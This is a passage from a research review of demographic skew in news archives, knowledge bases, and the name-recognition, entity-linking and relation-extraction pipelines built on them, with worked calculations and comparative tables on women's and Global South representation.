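Participation fell from 116 countries in 2020 because the project could no longer subsidise national teams. Macharia and colleagues argue that the weighting keeps the rounds comparable, but it can only rebalance data from the countries that took part, not replace data from those that dropped out. The project was also unable to have two people code the same story, so it can't measure how often coders would disagree.

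The noise matters for one of the project's stronger claims, that gender inequality is much more acute in the news than in real life and that "reality" fails to explain 65% to 75% of it. The claim rests on a comparison across countries, in which several indices of equality in society account for only 25% to 35% of the variation in an index of equality in the news. A loose relationship between the indices does not show that news exaggerates inequality, and noise in the news index would weaken the relationship by itself. The news index runs from −100 (only men) to +100 (only women), and Guyana's score went from −83 in 2020 to −23 in 2025, which is unlikely to reflect an equally large change in its newsrooms.

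Longer counts do not depend on a single day's news. *Radar de Parité* (2023) used software to find the people quoted in 282,512 French-language Canadian stories over 15 months, and 28.3% were women. The share ranged from 25.2% in *Le Journal de Montréal* to 32.9% at Radio-Canada, a gap of nearly eight points between outlets in the same language and country. The software mistook many men's names for women's, which suggests that the true shares are somewhat lower. *Structural Under-Representation of Women in News* (2026) uses data from a similar Canadian project, the Gender Gap Tracker, which has counted quotations from women and men in about 3.5 million articles since October 2018.

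### The archives that researchers mine

The standard relation extraction dataset was built on the Linguistic Data Consortium's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2008), and none of the figures above can be assumed to hold for that archive. It contains over 1.8 million articles from one American newspaper, published between 1 January 1987 and 19 June 2007, so anyone who became prominent later is missing or appears only as a minor figure. Library staff tagged more than 1.5 million of the articles by hand with people, organisations, places and topics. These tags would make it fairly easy to count countries and possible to count women, but the catalogue gives neither count. Women's share of the relation extraction dataset is a narrower measure, because the matching discarded nearly all of the archive.

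*The New York Times Annotated Corpus* also leaves out the wire service stories the paper printed. Newspapers rely on wire services to cover events where they have no correspondent, so the omission probably removes more foreigners than Americans.

The data provider withdrew the archive from the consortium's catalogue as of February 2024, but its text remains in derived datasets. The University of Pennsylvania's *News Sub-domain Named Entity Recognition*, which the consortium catalogued in 2023, contains over 20,000 sentences from the archive.

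*Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) compared how four daily papers, including the *Times*, reported deadly events at home and abroad. It estimated that all four reported only about half of the foreign events with ten or fewer casualties, while the *Times* reported nearly all domestic events of that size. The estimate of half is rough because the study inferred the missing events from the pattern of death counts in the articles. The *Times* had the smallest gap between foreign and domestic coverage of the four, so it may be a better source on other countries than many newspapers are.

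Newswire is the other traditional source. Reuters Corpus Volume 1 contains about 800,000 English stories that Reuters, a London-based agency, issued from August 1996 to August 1997. The stories have codes for region, topic and industry, but not for the gender of the people in them. Reuters sells news to clients in many countries, so its coverage should be geographically broader than a New York paper's, although much of it is about companies and markets.

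Newer collections draw on thousands of websites. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (2022) describes Quotebank, a set of 235 million quotations with their likely speakers, which software extracted from 196 million English news articles. The Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, or GDELT, monitors news in over 100 languages, translates much of it into English, and records the people, places and events that its software finds. Kwak and An (2016), in *Two Tales of the World*, compared GDELT with Event Registry, a similar service, using data from the first day of ten months in 2015.

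| Archive | Publisher | Language | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times Annotated Corpus | one American newspaper | English | January 1987 to June 2007 |
| Reuters Corpus Volume 1 | one agency, based in London | English | August 1996 to August 1997 |
| Quotebank | many news sites | English | September 2008 to April 2020 |
| GDELT, sample by Kwak and An | 63,268 websites | about 64 languages a day; 40.6% of articles in English | ten days in 2015 |
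| Event Registry, sample by Kwak and An | 20,754 websites | 14 languages; 51.8% of articles in English | ten days in 2015 |

Even the multilingual collections do not represent languages in proportion to their speakers. The same ten languages supplied the most articles in both samples, and Hindi and Bengali were not among them, though each has more than 200 million speakers. Both samples had more articles in German than in Chinese.

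The most prolific 10% of sites published 79% of the articles in GDELT and 78% of those in Event Registry. Among the 100 largest sites in each dataset, Kwak and An found almost no relation between how much a site published and how many visitors it had. Sampling articles at random will therefore over-represent prolific publishers, whether or not many people read them.

### English-only filters and American source lists

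Researchers often narrow these collections further by keeping only English articles or only outlets from one country. These choices remove different things. The top story in Mali on the 2025 monitoring day was a move to reduce the number of political parties and outlaw protests. Four kinds of outlet might have covered it:

| Outlet | English-only filter | United States source list |
|---|---|---|
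| A French-language paper in Bamako | removed | removed |
| An English-language paper in Lagos | kept | removed |
| A Spanish-language paper in Miami | removed | kept |
| An English-language paper in New York | kept | kept |

The language filter removes most of Mali's own press, and the source list also removes the press of neighbouring countries. A dataset with both filters would contain only American papers' English-language coverage of Mali, if there was any. A reporter in Bamako could call party leaders, magistrates and student organisers, while a reporter in New York with space for 500 words might quote Mali's military ruler, an American official and an analyst in Washington. Even if every fact in the American article were correct, the dataset would contain two Americans and only one Malian, who was already famous.

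If the story had broken in Nigeria, the English filter would have kept much of the local press, and the source list would have caused nearly all the loss of coverage. The two effects are therefore worth measuring separately. Keeping only English articles would have discarded 59% of GDELT's 2015 sample.

Losing local outlets matters because most events get little coverage elsewhere. *Scalable prediction of global online media news virality* (2018) cites earlier research showing that reports of an event usually stay within its own geographic and cultural region. It also notes that GDELT leans towards American domestic news, a bias the researchers tried to offset by sampling sites and events country by country.

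English-language outlets also differ in which places they cover. *Quantum Criticism* (2020) mapped the places named in several outlets' articles. The places named in the American magazine *Slate* clustered in the coastal United States, the British Isles and southern France. The BBC mostly named places in Britain, Ireland and the United States, with several references to former British colonies such as India, Australia and South Africa. Adding British outlets to a list of American ones would therefore improve coverage of the Commonwealth, but would probably improve coverage of Mali less.

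An event's size only partly explains why media in other countries cover it. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 study by Eisensee and Strömberg, which found that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. Distance, trade and cultural ties could all contribute to such differences. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) reports that decades of research on foreign news have consistently found a preference for nearby countries and an influence of power relations between countries.

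A country's wealth does not fully explain how much coverage it gets. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with records of where landslides happen. By both of its measures, Poland and Portugal got more coverage than the records would predict and Tajikistan got less, but South Africa also got more. The study looked at German news, and English-language papers will favour different countries.

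### Checking GDELT against other records

GDELT covers news in many languages, but it is hard to establish how accurately it represents the world. Kwak and An found that GDELT and Event Registry used largely different sources, sharing only 13,867 websites. Yet when they ranked countries by the number of articles mentioning them, the rankings from the two datasets had a correlation of 0.867, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They took this as evidence that journalists share a sense of which countries matter.

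That reading is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Any two large news collections will mention the United States more than Tuvalu, and across about two hundred countries, such differences alone produce a high correlation. Agreement between two collections also doesn't show that either is accurate, since both could under-represent the same places. Kwak and An say that no ground truth exists for world news. Their map shows the United States, Britain, Germany and Spain as over-represented in Event Registry, but it compares news with land area, which is a poor reference for a dataset about people.

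Comparisons with databases of protests and conflicts have the same problem. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues extracted protests in six European countries over seven years from GDELT, and had to collect additional data for the results to withstand scrutiny. They write that such data pass through a long chain of partly invisible processing steps, and that the size of the database can hide flaws in the data. ACLED (2022), which compiles its own conflict database, reviewed GDELT and several other rival databases and concluded that sourcing and coding rules can produce drastically different pictures of political violence.

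ACLED has an interest in that conclusion. In *Measurement Sophistry*, Öberg (2025) criticises ACLED researchers for using their own database as the standard in a related comparison, when a fair test would need reference data close to the truth. Öberg directs another competitor, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, but the objection is sound. If two databases disagree about how many protests a country had, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

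For datasets about people, it matters more whether GDELT extracts the right names. GDELT's extraction software is not public, so Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, built an open-source imitation and ran it on 193,550 English articles from 8,729 publishers. Its lists of people matched GDELT's with a score of 0.65, which would mean that about 65% of the names were the same if the lists were equally long. Locations also scored 0.65, and organisations scored 0.42. Errors in either program could explain the mismatch. Either way, researchers who add, say, Malian newspapers to a GDELT dataset can't process them in quite the same way, so some differences between the old and new material would come from the software.

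### Who gets quoted

*Quotegraph* (2025) shows most clearly who appears in a large English-language news collection. It is a network built from news quotations that links speakers to the people they mention. Its demographic figures count each person once per link, so a president with 10,000 links counts 10,000 times as much as someone with one.

Americans make up 48.4% of these appearances, and most of the rest are by people from other English-speaking countries. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so its representation ratio is 11.5. In Kronk's count of Wikidata, Americans had 9.5% of citizenship statements. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts appearances and the other counts statements about people, but the fivefold difference suggests that using English-language news adds far more American skew than the knowledge base does.

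Men appear in about 87% of the network's interactions. The study counts the ends of links, so this seems to mean that about 87% of the ends are men and 13% are women. Women's share is half what it is in the global monitoring project and well below their share of Wikidata. Part of the reason is that athletes are the largest occupational group and politicians are the best-connected people. Counting by links also favours the most prominent people in each field, who are more often men. A model trained on these quotations would learn mostly from what athletes and politicians say about each other.

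The gender gap is smaller, but still large, in a dataset of expert opinion. *Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) found that women were 24% of expert mentions, almost the same as the monitoring project's 23% for print and broadcast news. The study excluded the 26.4% of mentions where it could not determine gender from the name. Women's share would be 18% if all of those were men and 44% if all were women, though neither extreme is likely. Names that software can't classify may well be disproportionately foreign, so excluding them could also hide a geographic skew.

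### News compared with other text

If news has a distinctive gender skew, a model trained on it will see a different mix of people from one trained on the web at large. Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023), in *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, offer a direct comparison. They counted words such as "man", "mother" and "grandfather" in 55 languages, as a percentage of all words:

| English text | Masculine words | Feminine words |
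|---|---|---|
| News (1,997 sentences) | 0.203% | 0.166% |
| Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web (100,000 documents) | 0.115% | 0.120% |

Masculine words make up 55% of the gendered words in news and 49% on the web. The higher share in news fits the other evidence, but the news sample is only about 45,000 words long, and masculine words outnumber feminine ones in it by fewer than 20.

Muller and colleagues nevertheless class English news as clearly masculine, because the gap of 0.037 is far larger than the listed standard error of 0.0003. However, the gap appears to be in percentage points and the standard error a fraction. In another English sample from the paper, about 43 of 23,211 words were gendered, and those counts give a standard error of 0.0003 as a fraction, or 0.03 percentage points. If the news sample's standard error is also a fraction, the gap is barely larger than the standard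 error and could easily be due to chance.

The paper also reports that news leans masculine in 30 of 45 languages. But the non-English sentences are translations of the same English ones, so this result is better evidence about translation than about news in those countries. For example, one English sentence describes a shark injuring a "13-year-old", and the Spanish translation makes the victim a boy. The Vietnamese count of references to men also includes some numbers, because *ba* means both "father" and "three".

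Word lists like this one miss names, pronouns and job titles, so they may not count a story about a male minister. They also pick up wives and mothers especially well. In the monitoring project, journalists identified 16% of women by their family status, compared with 5% of men. A count of family words therefore tends to make news look more balanced between men and women than a count of people would.

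German newswire provides stronger evidence. For *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language* (2024), annotators labeled the nouns referring to people in text from DPA, Germany's main news agency, and in a control collection. Where the context revealed the person's gender, 80% of the nouns in the DPA text referred to men. In the control collection, 45% referred to men and 53% to women. A researcher who switched from the DPA text to the control collection would therefore go from mostly mentions of men to slightly more mentions of women, without changing language.

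## How matching, ranking and filtering change who remains

A person who has a knowledge-base entry and appears in the news can still be missing from the finished dataset. Software may fail to recognise the name as a person's, or fail to link it to the right entry. Many datasets then keep only people with a stored relation, a minimum number of mentions or an English label. Each of these steps can change the mix of people. Tests of name recognition have mostly found small differences between women and men, and larger ones by ethnicity and language. Linking software does badly with little-known people who share a name with someone famous. There is much less evidence on how the later filters change the mix.

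### The arithmetic of selection

A step that removes most people doesn't necessarily add skew. If a filter discards 99% of the women and 99% of the men, women's share stays the same. The share changes only when women get through at a different rate from men. The change is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of women divided by the number of men:

odds after all steps = starting odds × relative rate at step 1 × relative rate at step 2 × …

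The relative rate at a step is the proportion of women who get through divided by the proportion of men who do, counting only people who got through every earlier step.

Women are 28.7% of the people with a stated gender in Kronk's count of Wikidata, which gives odds of 0.403. To illustrate the calculation with invented rates, suppose that a knowledge base has 100,000 people in that ratio, and that the news mentions 35% of the women and 50% of the men, a relative rate of 0.7. Software then links 72% of the women mentioned and 80% of the men mentioned, a relative rate of 0.9.

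| Stage | Women | Men | Odds | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the knowledge base | 28,700 | 71,300 | 0.403 | 28.7% |
| Also mentioned in the news | 10,045 | 35,650 | 0.282 | 22.0% |
| Also linked to the right entry | 7,232 | 28,520 | 0.254 | 20.2% |

The formula gives the same answer without the headcounts, since 0.403 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.254 and 0.254 ÷ 1.254 = 20.2%. It works for any two groups, such as Malians and Americans.

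The order of the steps doesn't affect the final share, but it does affect the relative rate at each step. Someone with neither a knowledge base entry nor any press coverage is counted as lost at whichever step comes first. Whether one step appears to cause most of the skew therefore depends partly on where the researcher put it in the sequence.

### Why the source figures can't be multiplied

Women are 26% of the people in print and broadcast news worldwide and 28.7% of those in Wikidata. People enter knowledge bases largely because the news covered them, so these are not independent selections, and it would be wrong to multiply their odds (0.351 × 0.403 = 0.141, or 12.4% women).

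In a hypothetical country of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the news covers 35 women and 100 men, so women are 26% of the people in the news. Knowledge base editors then create entries for those 135 people and nobody else. Matching the news to the knowledge base returns the same 135 people, so women are still 26%. Multiplying the ratios of women to men in the two sources would wrongly give 11% women, because it would count the newsrooms' choices twice.

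The actual overlap is smaller, since knowledge bases also take people from sports databases and library catalogues. The calculation requires the relative rate of news mentions among people who already have entries. The worldwide news figure doesn't provide that rate because it also includes passers-by, who rarely have entries.

The relative rate could even be above 1. If women have to be more notable than men to get an entry, as the 2016 study of Wikipedia's "glass ceiling" suggested, the women who have one may be in the news more often than the men. A researcher could measure the rate for a given archive by searching it for a random sample of the women and men in the knowledge base.

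### Recognising a name as a person

A named entity recogniser is software that finds names in text and sorts them into people, places and organisations. If it mistakes a woman called Charlotte for the city in North Carolina, she drops out of the dataset before anyone looks for her entry in the knowledge base.

Older recognisers often made this mistake. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) tested five widely used recognisers on 139 years of American baby names, placed in short sentences such as "Charlotte is a person". The recognisers generally missed more girls' names than boys'. One, Flair, tagged Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora as places. In 2018, 39,471 American girls received those names, while 20,930 boys received the five most common boys' names that Flair got wrong.

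Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, found that ethnicity affected name recognition more than gender did. They inserted 123 first names into texts that included 289 sentences from a news test set. Stanford's CoreNLP recognised 97% of white women's names and 96% of white men's, but only 81% of Black women's. Averaged across the four groups of names (Black, Hispanic, Muslim and white), the recognition rate for women's names was 0.97 to 1.02 times the rate for men's in five of the six systems. It was 0.78 times the men's rate in the sixth, a small model that recognised fewer than half of the names. Each group had only about 15 women's and 15 men's names, so a few awkward ones, such as Santiago, could affect the results noticeably.

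This is partly because several of these recognisers were trained on CoNLL-2003, a hand-labelled collection of Reuters stories from 1996. Mishra and colleagues found that it contains far more men's names and white people's names than others. The people Reuters covered in 1996 therefore influenced which names software could find in other newspapers more than twenty years later.

Commercial products had similar problems. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested tools from Amazon, Google and Microsoft that find names in order to delete them. Among first names that are equally common in the United States, Google's tool missed 51% of those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 19% of those associated with white people. Many of the names that were hardest to detect had two letters and were also English words, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Gender had no consistent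 effect, with Amazon's tool doing slightly better on girls' names and Google's on boys' names.

Names that are also ordinary words cause more recognition errors for some groups than for others. The named entity recognition tools missed Blessing, mostly a Black name in the data, far more often than Joy. *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers Work Well on Global Englishes?* (2024) cites a 2006 experiment in which a recogniser trained on Western English did poorly on South African text, where Peace is a common name.

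Mansfield and colleagues mostly tested the tools on first names alone in customer-service messages. That is harder than finding names in news articles, which usually give a full name at first mention. When the researchers used the full names of members of Congress, the tools missed only 7% to 13%.

Newer tests also find little difference by gender. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues trained models to find names, addresses and other identifying details in American medical notes. The gap between women's and men's names was generally below five percentage points. But BERT, a small language model widely used for this task, found 99% of American details and only 75% to 83% of those typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali speakers. These figures include addresses and phone numbers, so the gap for names alone could be smaller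 or larger.

More varied training data nearly closed the gap. After training on details from several languages, BERT found at least 98% of them, even for a language that Zambare and colleagues had left out of the training. This is therefore one of the easier sources of skew to fix, at least in English text. In Arabic text, *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) found that most language models recognised Western people's names better than Arab ones, by about five points on a standard accuracy score.

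Large language models can also find names in text without special training. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them on real but unusual names that differ by one letter from a place, company, mineral, syndrome or bacterium, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name close to Albania. Nearly all the models found at least 96% of common American first names but only 59% to 87% of the unusual ones. Google's later Gemini 3.0 models found 92% to 93% of the unusual names, so this weakness is shrinking fast. The test used names chosen to be confusing and did not compare genders or ethnic groups.

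Better recognisers don't fix the gaps in existing datasets. The *Times*–Freebase dataset dates from 2010, so it still has any gaps that the software of that time left.

### Linking the name to the right entry

Once software has found a name in a text, an entity linker chooses among the entries that share it. A typical linker weighs how well each entry fits the surrounding words and how likely the name is to mean that entry in general. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge base construction, linkers usually estimate that general likelihood by counting Wikipedia links. If most links that read "Elvis" lead to Elvis Presley, the linker starts out favouring Presley over Elvis Costello.

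Suppose that 98 of every 100 links with the name Abe Lincoln lead to the president and two lead to a trombonist of the same name. A linker that multiplies each man's share of the links by how well the surrounding words fit him will choose the trombonist only if the words fit him more than 49 times as well as they fit the president. This rule is sensible if the goal is to be right as often as possible, but its errors fall mostly on the less famous person.

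In *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021) tested eight entity linkers on short passages from the web, using 904 groups of entries that share a name. The best score was 0.35 out of 1 for the less famous entry in each group, compared with 0.93 for obscure entries with distinctive names. Obscurity was therefore a serious problem only when an entry shared its name with a more famous one.

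They made the test harder by shortening full names to the part that the entries had in common, so "John Smith" became "Smith". Even for the famous entries, scores were no higher than 0.57. Two people who read a sample of the passages scored about 0.95, but they had only two entries to choose from.

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, kept the shared names whole and built one test entirely from people. It has 2,093 groups of namesakes, including the artist Yoko Ono and a judoka of the same name. The systems had to find the right person's Wikipedia page for questions such as which sport Yoko Ono plays. Two of the systems relied on entity linkers:

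| Linker | Right page ranked first, most famous person | Right page ranked first, less famous people | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 0.61 |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 0.77 |

For questions about a less famous person, Bootleg ranked a namesake's page above the right one 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the most famous person with that name. As well as removing people from a mined dataset, these errors would attach the judoka's sentences to the artist, who would then appear more often than the news warrants.

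Linkers are still less accurate on rare entries. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested several on captioned images in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese. The best existing system was right 81.1% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 15 to 40 percentage points lower on the rarest 5% of entries, depending on how rarity was defined. Entries with few page views and entries with few Wikidata statements were about equally hard to link, and the two groups were largely different. A person can therefore be well known locally and still be hard to link because Wikidata has little information about them. This is a particular risk for people from poorer countries, whose entries tend to be less detailed.

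Pengpun and colleagues then let a model reason step by step and search English Wikipedia before answering. Overall accuracy rose to 87.9%. On entries with articles in the fewest languages, it rose from 47.6% to 63.9%, so more than a third of those answers were still wrong.

These tests compare famous entries with obscure ones, so they don't measure gender skew. Some skew is plausible, because linkers use Wikipedia's network of links to judge popularity, and *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) found that articles about men are disproportionately central in that network. But first names usually distinguish women from men, so this would matter mainly when a text gives only a surname. Even then it would not always favour the man, since a linker is more likely to match "Curie" to Marie than to Pierre.

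### People who have no entry

Entity-linking software matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base, so it can't correctly link a person who has no entry. If a text mentions a judoka named Yoko Ono and the knowledge base contains only the artist, the software can either leave the name unlinked, which drops the judoka from the dataset, or link it to the artist.

Linkers differ in how often they decline to answer. In the test by Provatorova and colleagues, GENRE always returned an entry, while WAT returned none for about 27% of the names. *Named Entity Linking with Entity Representation by Multiple Embeddings* (2022) shows that requiring a closer match prevented more false links but left more people who did have entries unlinked. Changing how close the match must be does not add entries for people who lack them.

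Better linking can do little to raise women's share when the knowledge base itself is skewed. In the invented example, perfect linking would raise their final share only from 20.2% to 22.0%. If the knowledge base had equal numbers of women and men and the two later rates stayed at 0.7 and 0.9, the share would be 38.7%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the women whom editors added would tend to be less prominent than those already there, so the news would mention a smaller proportion of them and the 0.7 would fall.

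### Requiring a stored relation

Distant supervision yields no labelled sentences about a woman whose knowledge base entry lacks the relevant fact. It also yields none for "born in" if her home village has no entry, because the relation then has nothing to link to.

People who have an entry can therefore still be excluded if it is thin. This may add little to the gender skew, since men's entries were only slightly fuller than women's in the professions that Zhang and Terveen studied. The effect on geographic skew may be much larger, since Western artists' entries are much fuller than other artists'.

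The choice of relations also affects who remains. According to Cai and O'Connor, the *Times*–Freebase dataset has 24 relation types. A dataset that keeps only company founders will lose more women than one that keeps only spouses, even if both start from the same articles and entries. Cai and O'Connor also found that newer datasets, including T-REx and RED-FM, still do not account for the labels that distant supervision misses.

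### Keeping only frequently mentioned people

Many pipelines drop people who appear only a few times, with good technical reason. A linker needs examples of how texts refer to a person, and *Named Entity Linking with Entity Representation by Multiple Embeddings* found fewer errors when each entry needed a minimum number of mentions.

A threshold can turn a modest difference in coverage into a large difference in who remains. In another invented example, a man has an 80% chance of another mention after each one, and a woman has a 75% chance. Men then average five mentions and women four. With a minimum of ten mentions, 13.4% of the men remain but only 7.5% of the women, so women remain at 0.56 times the rate of men. With a minimum of 20, that ratio falls to 0.29. Real news coverage is more concentrated on a few people, which could make the effect weaker.

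Whether a threshold raises or lowers women's share also depends on what it counts. Men dominate the network of English-language news quotations, which suggests that requiring a minimum number of quotations would remove women disproportionately. But in Wikipedia, the shortage of women is greatest among people with an article in only one language, so requiring articles in several languages could raise women's share slightly.

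Ranking has much the same effect as a threshold, because someone has to decide where to cut off the list. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) describes a method that builds lists of names by searching Wikipedia with questions such as "Which city?". The searches returned mainly popular entries, which limited the variety of names in the resulting dataset. Some face datasets similarly include celebrities based on how often their names appear on the web.

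### Requiring an English label

Software built for English often ignores entries that have no English name. Pengpun and colleagues' test is stricter. The correct answer is always the title of an English Wikipedia article, even when the text is in Tamil, so anyone without such an article could not be included.

Requiring an English name could exclude a large share of people. Kronk's 2026 download, in which everyone has an English name, is about 37% smaller than the 2022 count of people in Wikidata. If the requirement explains the whole difference, it removed at least 37% of people.

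Names in other scripts are also harder to match because their English spellings vary. Pengpun and colleagues found that exact-word search often finds an entry only when given the right English spelling. Their best model scored 85.8% with exact-word search and 87.9% with a search that compares meanings across languages.

The filter clearly favours people known in English, but it could raise or lower women's share of the dataset. In 2014, women's share of biographies was higher in Korean Wikipedia than in English, and lower in German. Removing people known only in Korean might therefore lower women's share, while removing people known only in German might raise it.

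## Relation extraction: what models learn from skewed examples

Relation extraction models trained on mined datasets pick up some of the skew in their examples, but not predictably. In the *Times*–Freebase dataset, women have far more family relationships per person than men and far fewer positions and memberships. Yet a model trained on it was worse at finding women's relationships than men's. Balancing the training data by gender has had mixed results, and in one experiment it may have disadvantaged people from poorer countries. Most of the evidence comes from small test sets and relies on Wikidata for people's gender and origin.

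### WikiGenderBias

Gaut, Sun and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure social bias in relation extraction models when they wrote *Towards Understanding Gender Bias in Relation Extraction* (2020). They could not use the *Times*–Freebase dataset as it was, because it records names and relations but not genders. *IntersectionRE*, by Layegh, Payberah and Matskin, reports that Gaut and colleagues considered a detailed fairness analysis of existing datasets infeasible. The *Times* data would also have given them few women to study. Layegh and colleagues later looked up the people in one version of it and found that women accounted for only 12.4% of the 30,818 records about people.

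Gaut and colleagues built WikiGenderBias, a set of more than 45,000 Wikipedia sentences labelled by distant supervision. It covers four relations: spouse, birth date, birthplace and "hypernym", which in practice means occupation. Human annotators labelled the 10% of sentences reserved for testing. Automatic labels are often wrong, and if the test labels were wrong more often for women, a model that treated everyone alike would appear to do worse on women.

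They scored models with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted facts that are true) and recall (the share of true facts that the model finds). Their disparity score is the difference between a model's F1 for men and for women. A model that scores 0.80 on men and 0.70 on women has a disparity of 0.10.

They found that performance differed by gender for spouses and occupations, but not for birth dates or birthplaces.

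Most of the corrections that Gaut and colleagues tried had disappointing results. One replaced people's names with neutral markers, another altered the numerical representations of words to remove the difference between masculine and feminine ones, and a third added copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. Gaut and colleagues concluded that existing methods of this kind made extraction worse because the models relied heavily on surface cues. According to Stranisci, Bassignana and colleagues, who later tested it on a larger scale in *Dissecting Biases in Relation Extraction* (2024), balancing the number of examples about women and men was the only correction that worked.

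### Names as shortcuts

Names are among the most important surface cues. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in three widely used test sets with others of the same type from Wikidata, such as one person's name with another's. The sentences still stated the same relations, so a model that read them properly should have given the same answers. But the F1 score of one strong model, LUKE, fell from 70.8 to 44.4 (out of 100) on one test set and from 88.9 to 39.4 on another. These drops are probably larger than random replacements would cause, because the paper chose names that gave little hint of the relation.

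A model could learn in this way to treat a woman's name as weak evidence of marriage, regardless of the rest of the sentence. The size of this effect is unknown because He and colleagues did not compare women's names with men's.

Their results also suggest that reducing a model's reliance on names need not make extraction much worse. They trained LUKE on pairs of sentences that differed only in the names, penalised it for giving different answers, and gave less weight to examples where the names drove the answer. LUKE then scored 62.4 on the first altered test set and 69.9 on the original, less than a point below its score before this training. Swapping names leaves other cues to gender in place, though, such as "her husband" in a sentence about Marie Curie.

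### Who is in the training data

Stranisci and colleagues studied both gender and origin, in three datasets and in a model trained on them. Their method has four steps:

1. Map each dataset's relations onto ten broad types, so that "occupation" in one dataset and "profession" in another both count as "field".
2. Collect the triples that involve at least one person, from the training data and from the model's output.
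3. Link each person to a Wikidata entry, and look up their gender and place of birth.
4. Compare women with men, and people born in the Global South with those born in the Global North.

They define the Global South as former colonies that score below 0.8 on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, education and life expectancy.

| | SREDFM | CrossRE | NYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | English Wikipedia | six subject areas, including news and politics | *New York Times* |
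| Labels | matched to Wikidata | added by hand | matched to Freebase |
| Training sentences about people | 1,199,046 | 297 | 19,709 |
| Women | 20.0% | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Born in the Global South | 18.9% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| No birthplace in Wikidata | 31% | 8% | 11% |

Stranisci and colleagues put women at 49.7% of the world's population and 24.1% of the people in Wikidata. For the Global South, the figures are 85% and 17.2%. These give two sets of representation ratios:

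| Group and reference population | SREDFM | CrossRE | NYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with the world | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Women, compared with Wikidata | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Global South, compared with the world | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Global South, compared with Wikidata | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

People from the Global South make up a slightly larger share of SREDFM than of Wikidata as a whole, so matching Wikidata to Wikipedia sentences seems to have added no geographic skew. The NYT dataset has a lower share of both groups than Wikidata does, which fits the other evidence about American news. The NYT comparison is looser because the dataset's relations came from Freebase rather than Wikidata.

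CrossRE has the smallest share of both groups, although people labelled it by hand. Hand labelling can correct a wrong relation without changing how many women the sentences mention. CrossRE is also very small, so a different selection of sentences could easily have shifted its percentages by several points.

### Which relations go with which group

To look for skewed associations, Stranisci and colleagues drew 100 random people from each group and calculated the average number of facts of each type per person. They did this ten times and tested whether the two groups' averages differed. These are some of the results for gender:

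| Facts per person | SREDFM, men | SREDFM, women | NYT, men | NYT, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with another person | 0.124 | 0.215 | 0.078 | 0.211 |
| Member of an organisation | 0.210 | 0.164 | 0.739 | 0.283 |
| Position held | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.012 |
| Connection with a place | 0.469 | 0.368 | 3.251 | 2.164 |

In the NYT data, a woman has 2.7 times as many relationship facts as a man, while a man has seven times as many facts about positions held. All four differences in the NYT data were statistically significant, but in SREDFM only the differences for relationships and places were.

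These averages also help explain why two studies of the *Times* data report different shares of women. Stranisci and colleagues counted people and found 17.3% women, while Layegh and colleagues counted records and found 12.4%. Across all the relations in NYT, men average about 4.2 facts each and women about 2.7. If women are 17.3% of the people, they should have about 12% of the facts, which is close to the second figure. The lower figure better describes what a model is trained on, because the model learns from the facts.

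The results for origin are less consistent. People from the Global South have more facts about places in all three datasets. In SREDFM, people from the Global North have 0.758 facts each about creative or other works, compared with 0.162 for those from the South. In SREDFM and CrossRE, people from the South have more facts about positions held, but in NYT, people from the North have more. The paper's text associates relationships in NYT with the South, but its table gives a higher figure for the North (0.077 against 0.025).

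The average number of place facts per person in NYT is also inconsistent, at about 3.1 in the gender comparison and 1.0 in the comparison by origin. Only 11% of people lack a birthplace, so both comparisons should cover nearly the same people, and the facts seem to have been counted differently. Differences within a comparison are therefore safer to use than the absolute numbers.

The significance tests also overstate the evidence, particularly for CrossRE. All of its averages for women are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that its training data includes only 55 women. If so, each "random sample" of women was the same 55 people, and the test treated ten copies of one number as ten separate measurements. Stranisci and colleagues report that relationships in CrossRE are associated with men, but women's average of 0.036 would amount to only two facts among the 55 women.

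### Two measures of a model's errors

Stranisci and colleagues then trained a recent relation extraction model, ReLiK, and examined its errors with two measures. The first, which they call the false positive balance, concerns the false facts that a model extracts:

false positive balance = (group's share of the model's false facts) − (group's share of the test data)

This follows the paper's text. A table caption describes the measure differently, subtracting the group's share of the *true* facts that the model extracted.

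The second measure is the recall gap, the difference between two groups in the share of true facts that the model finds:

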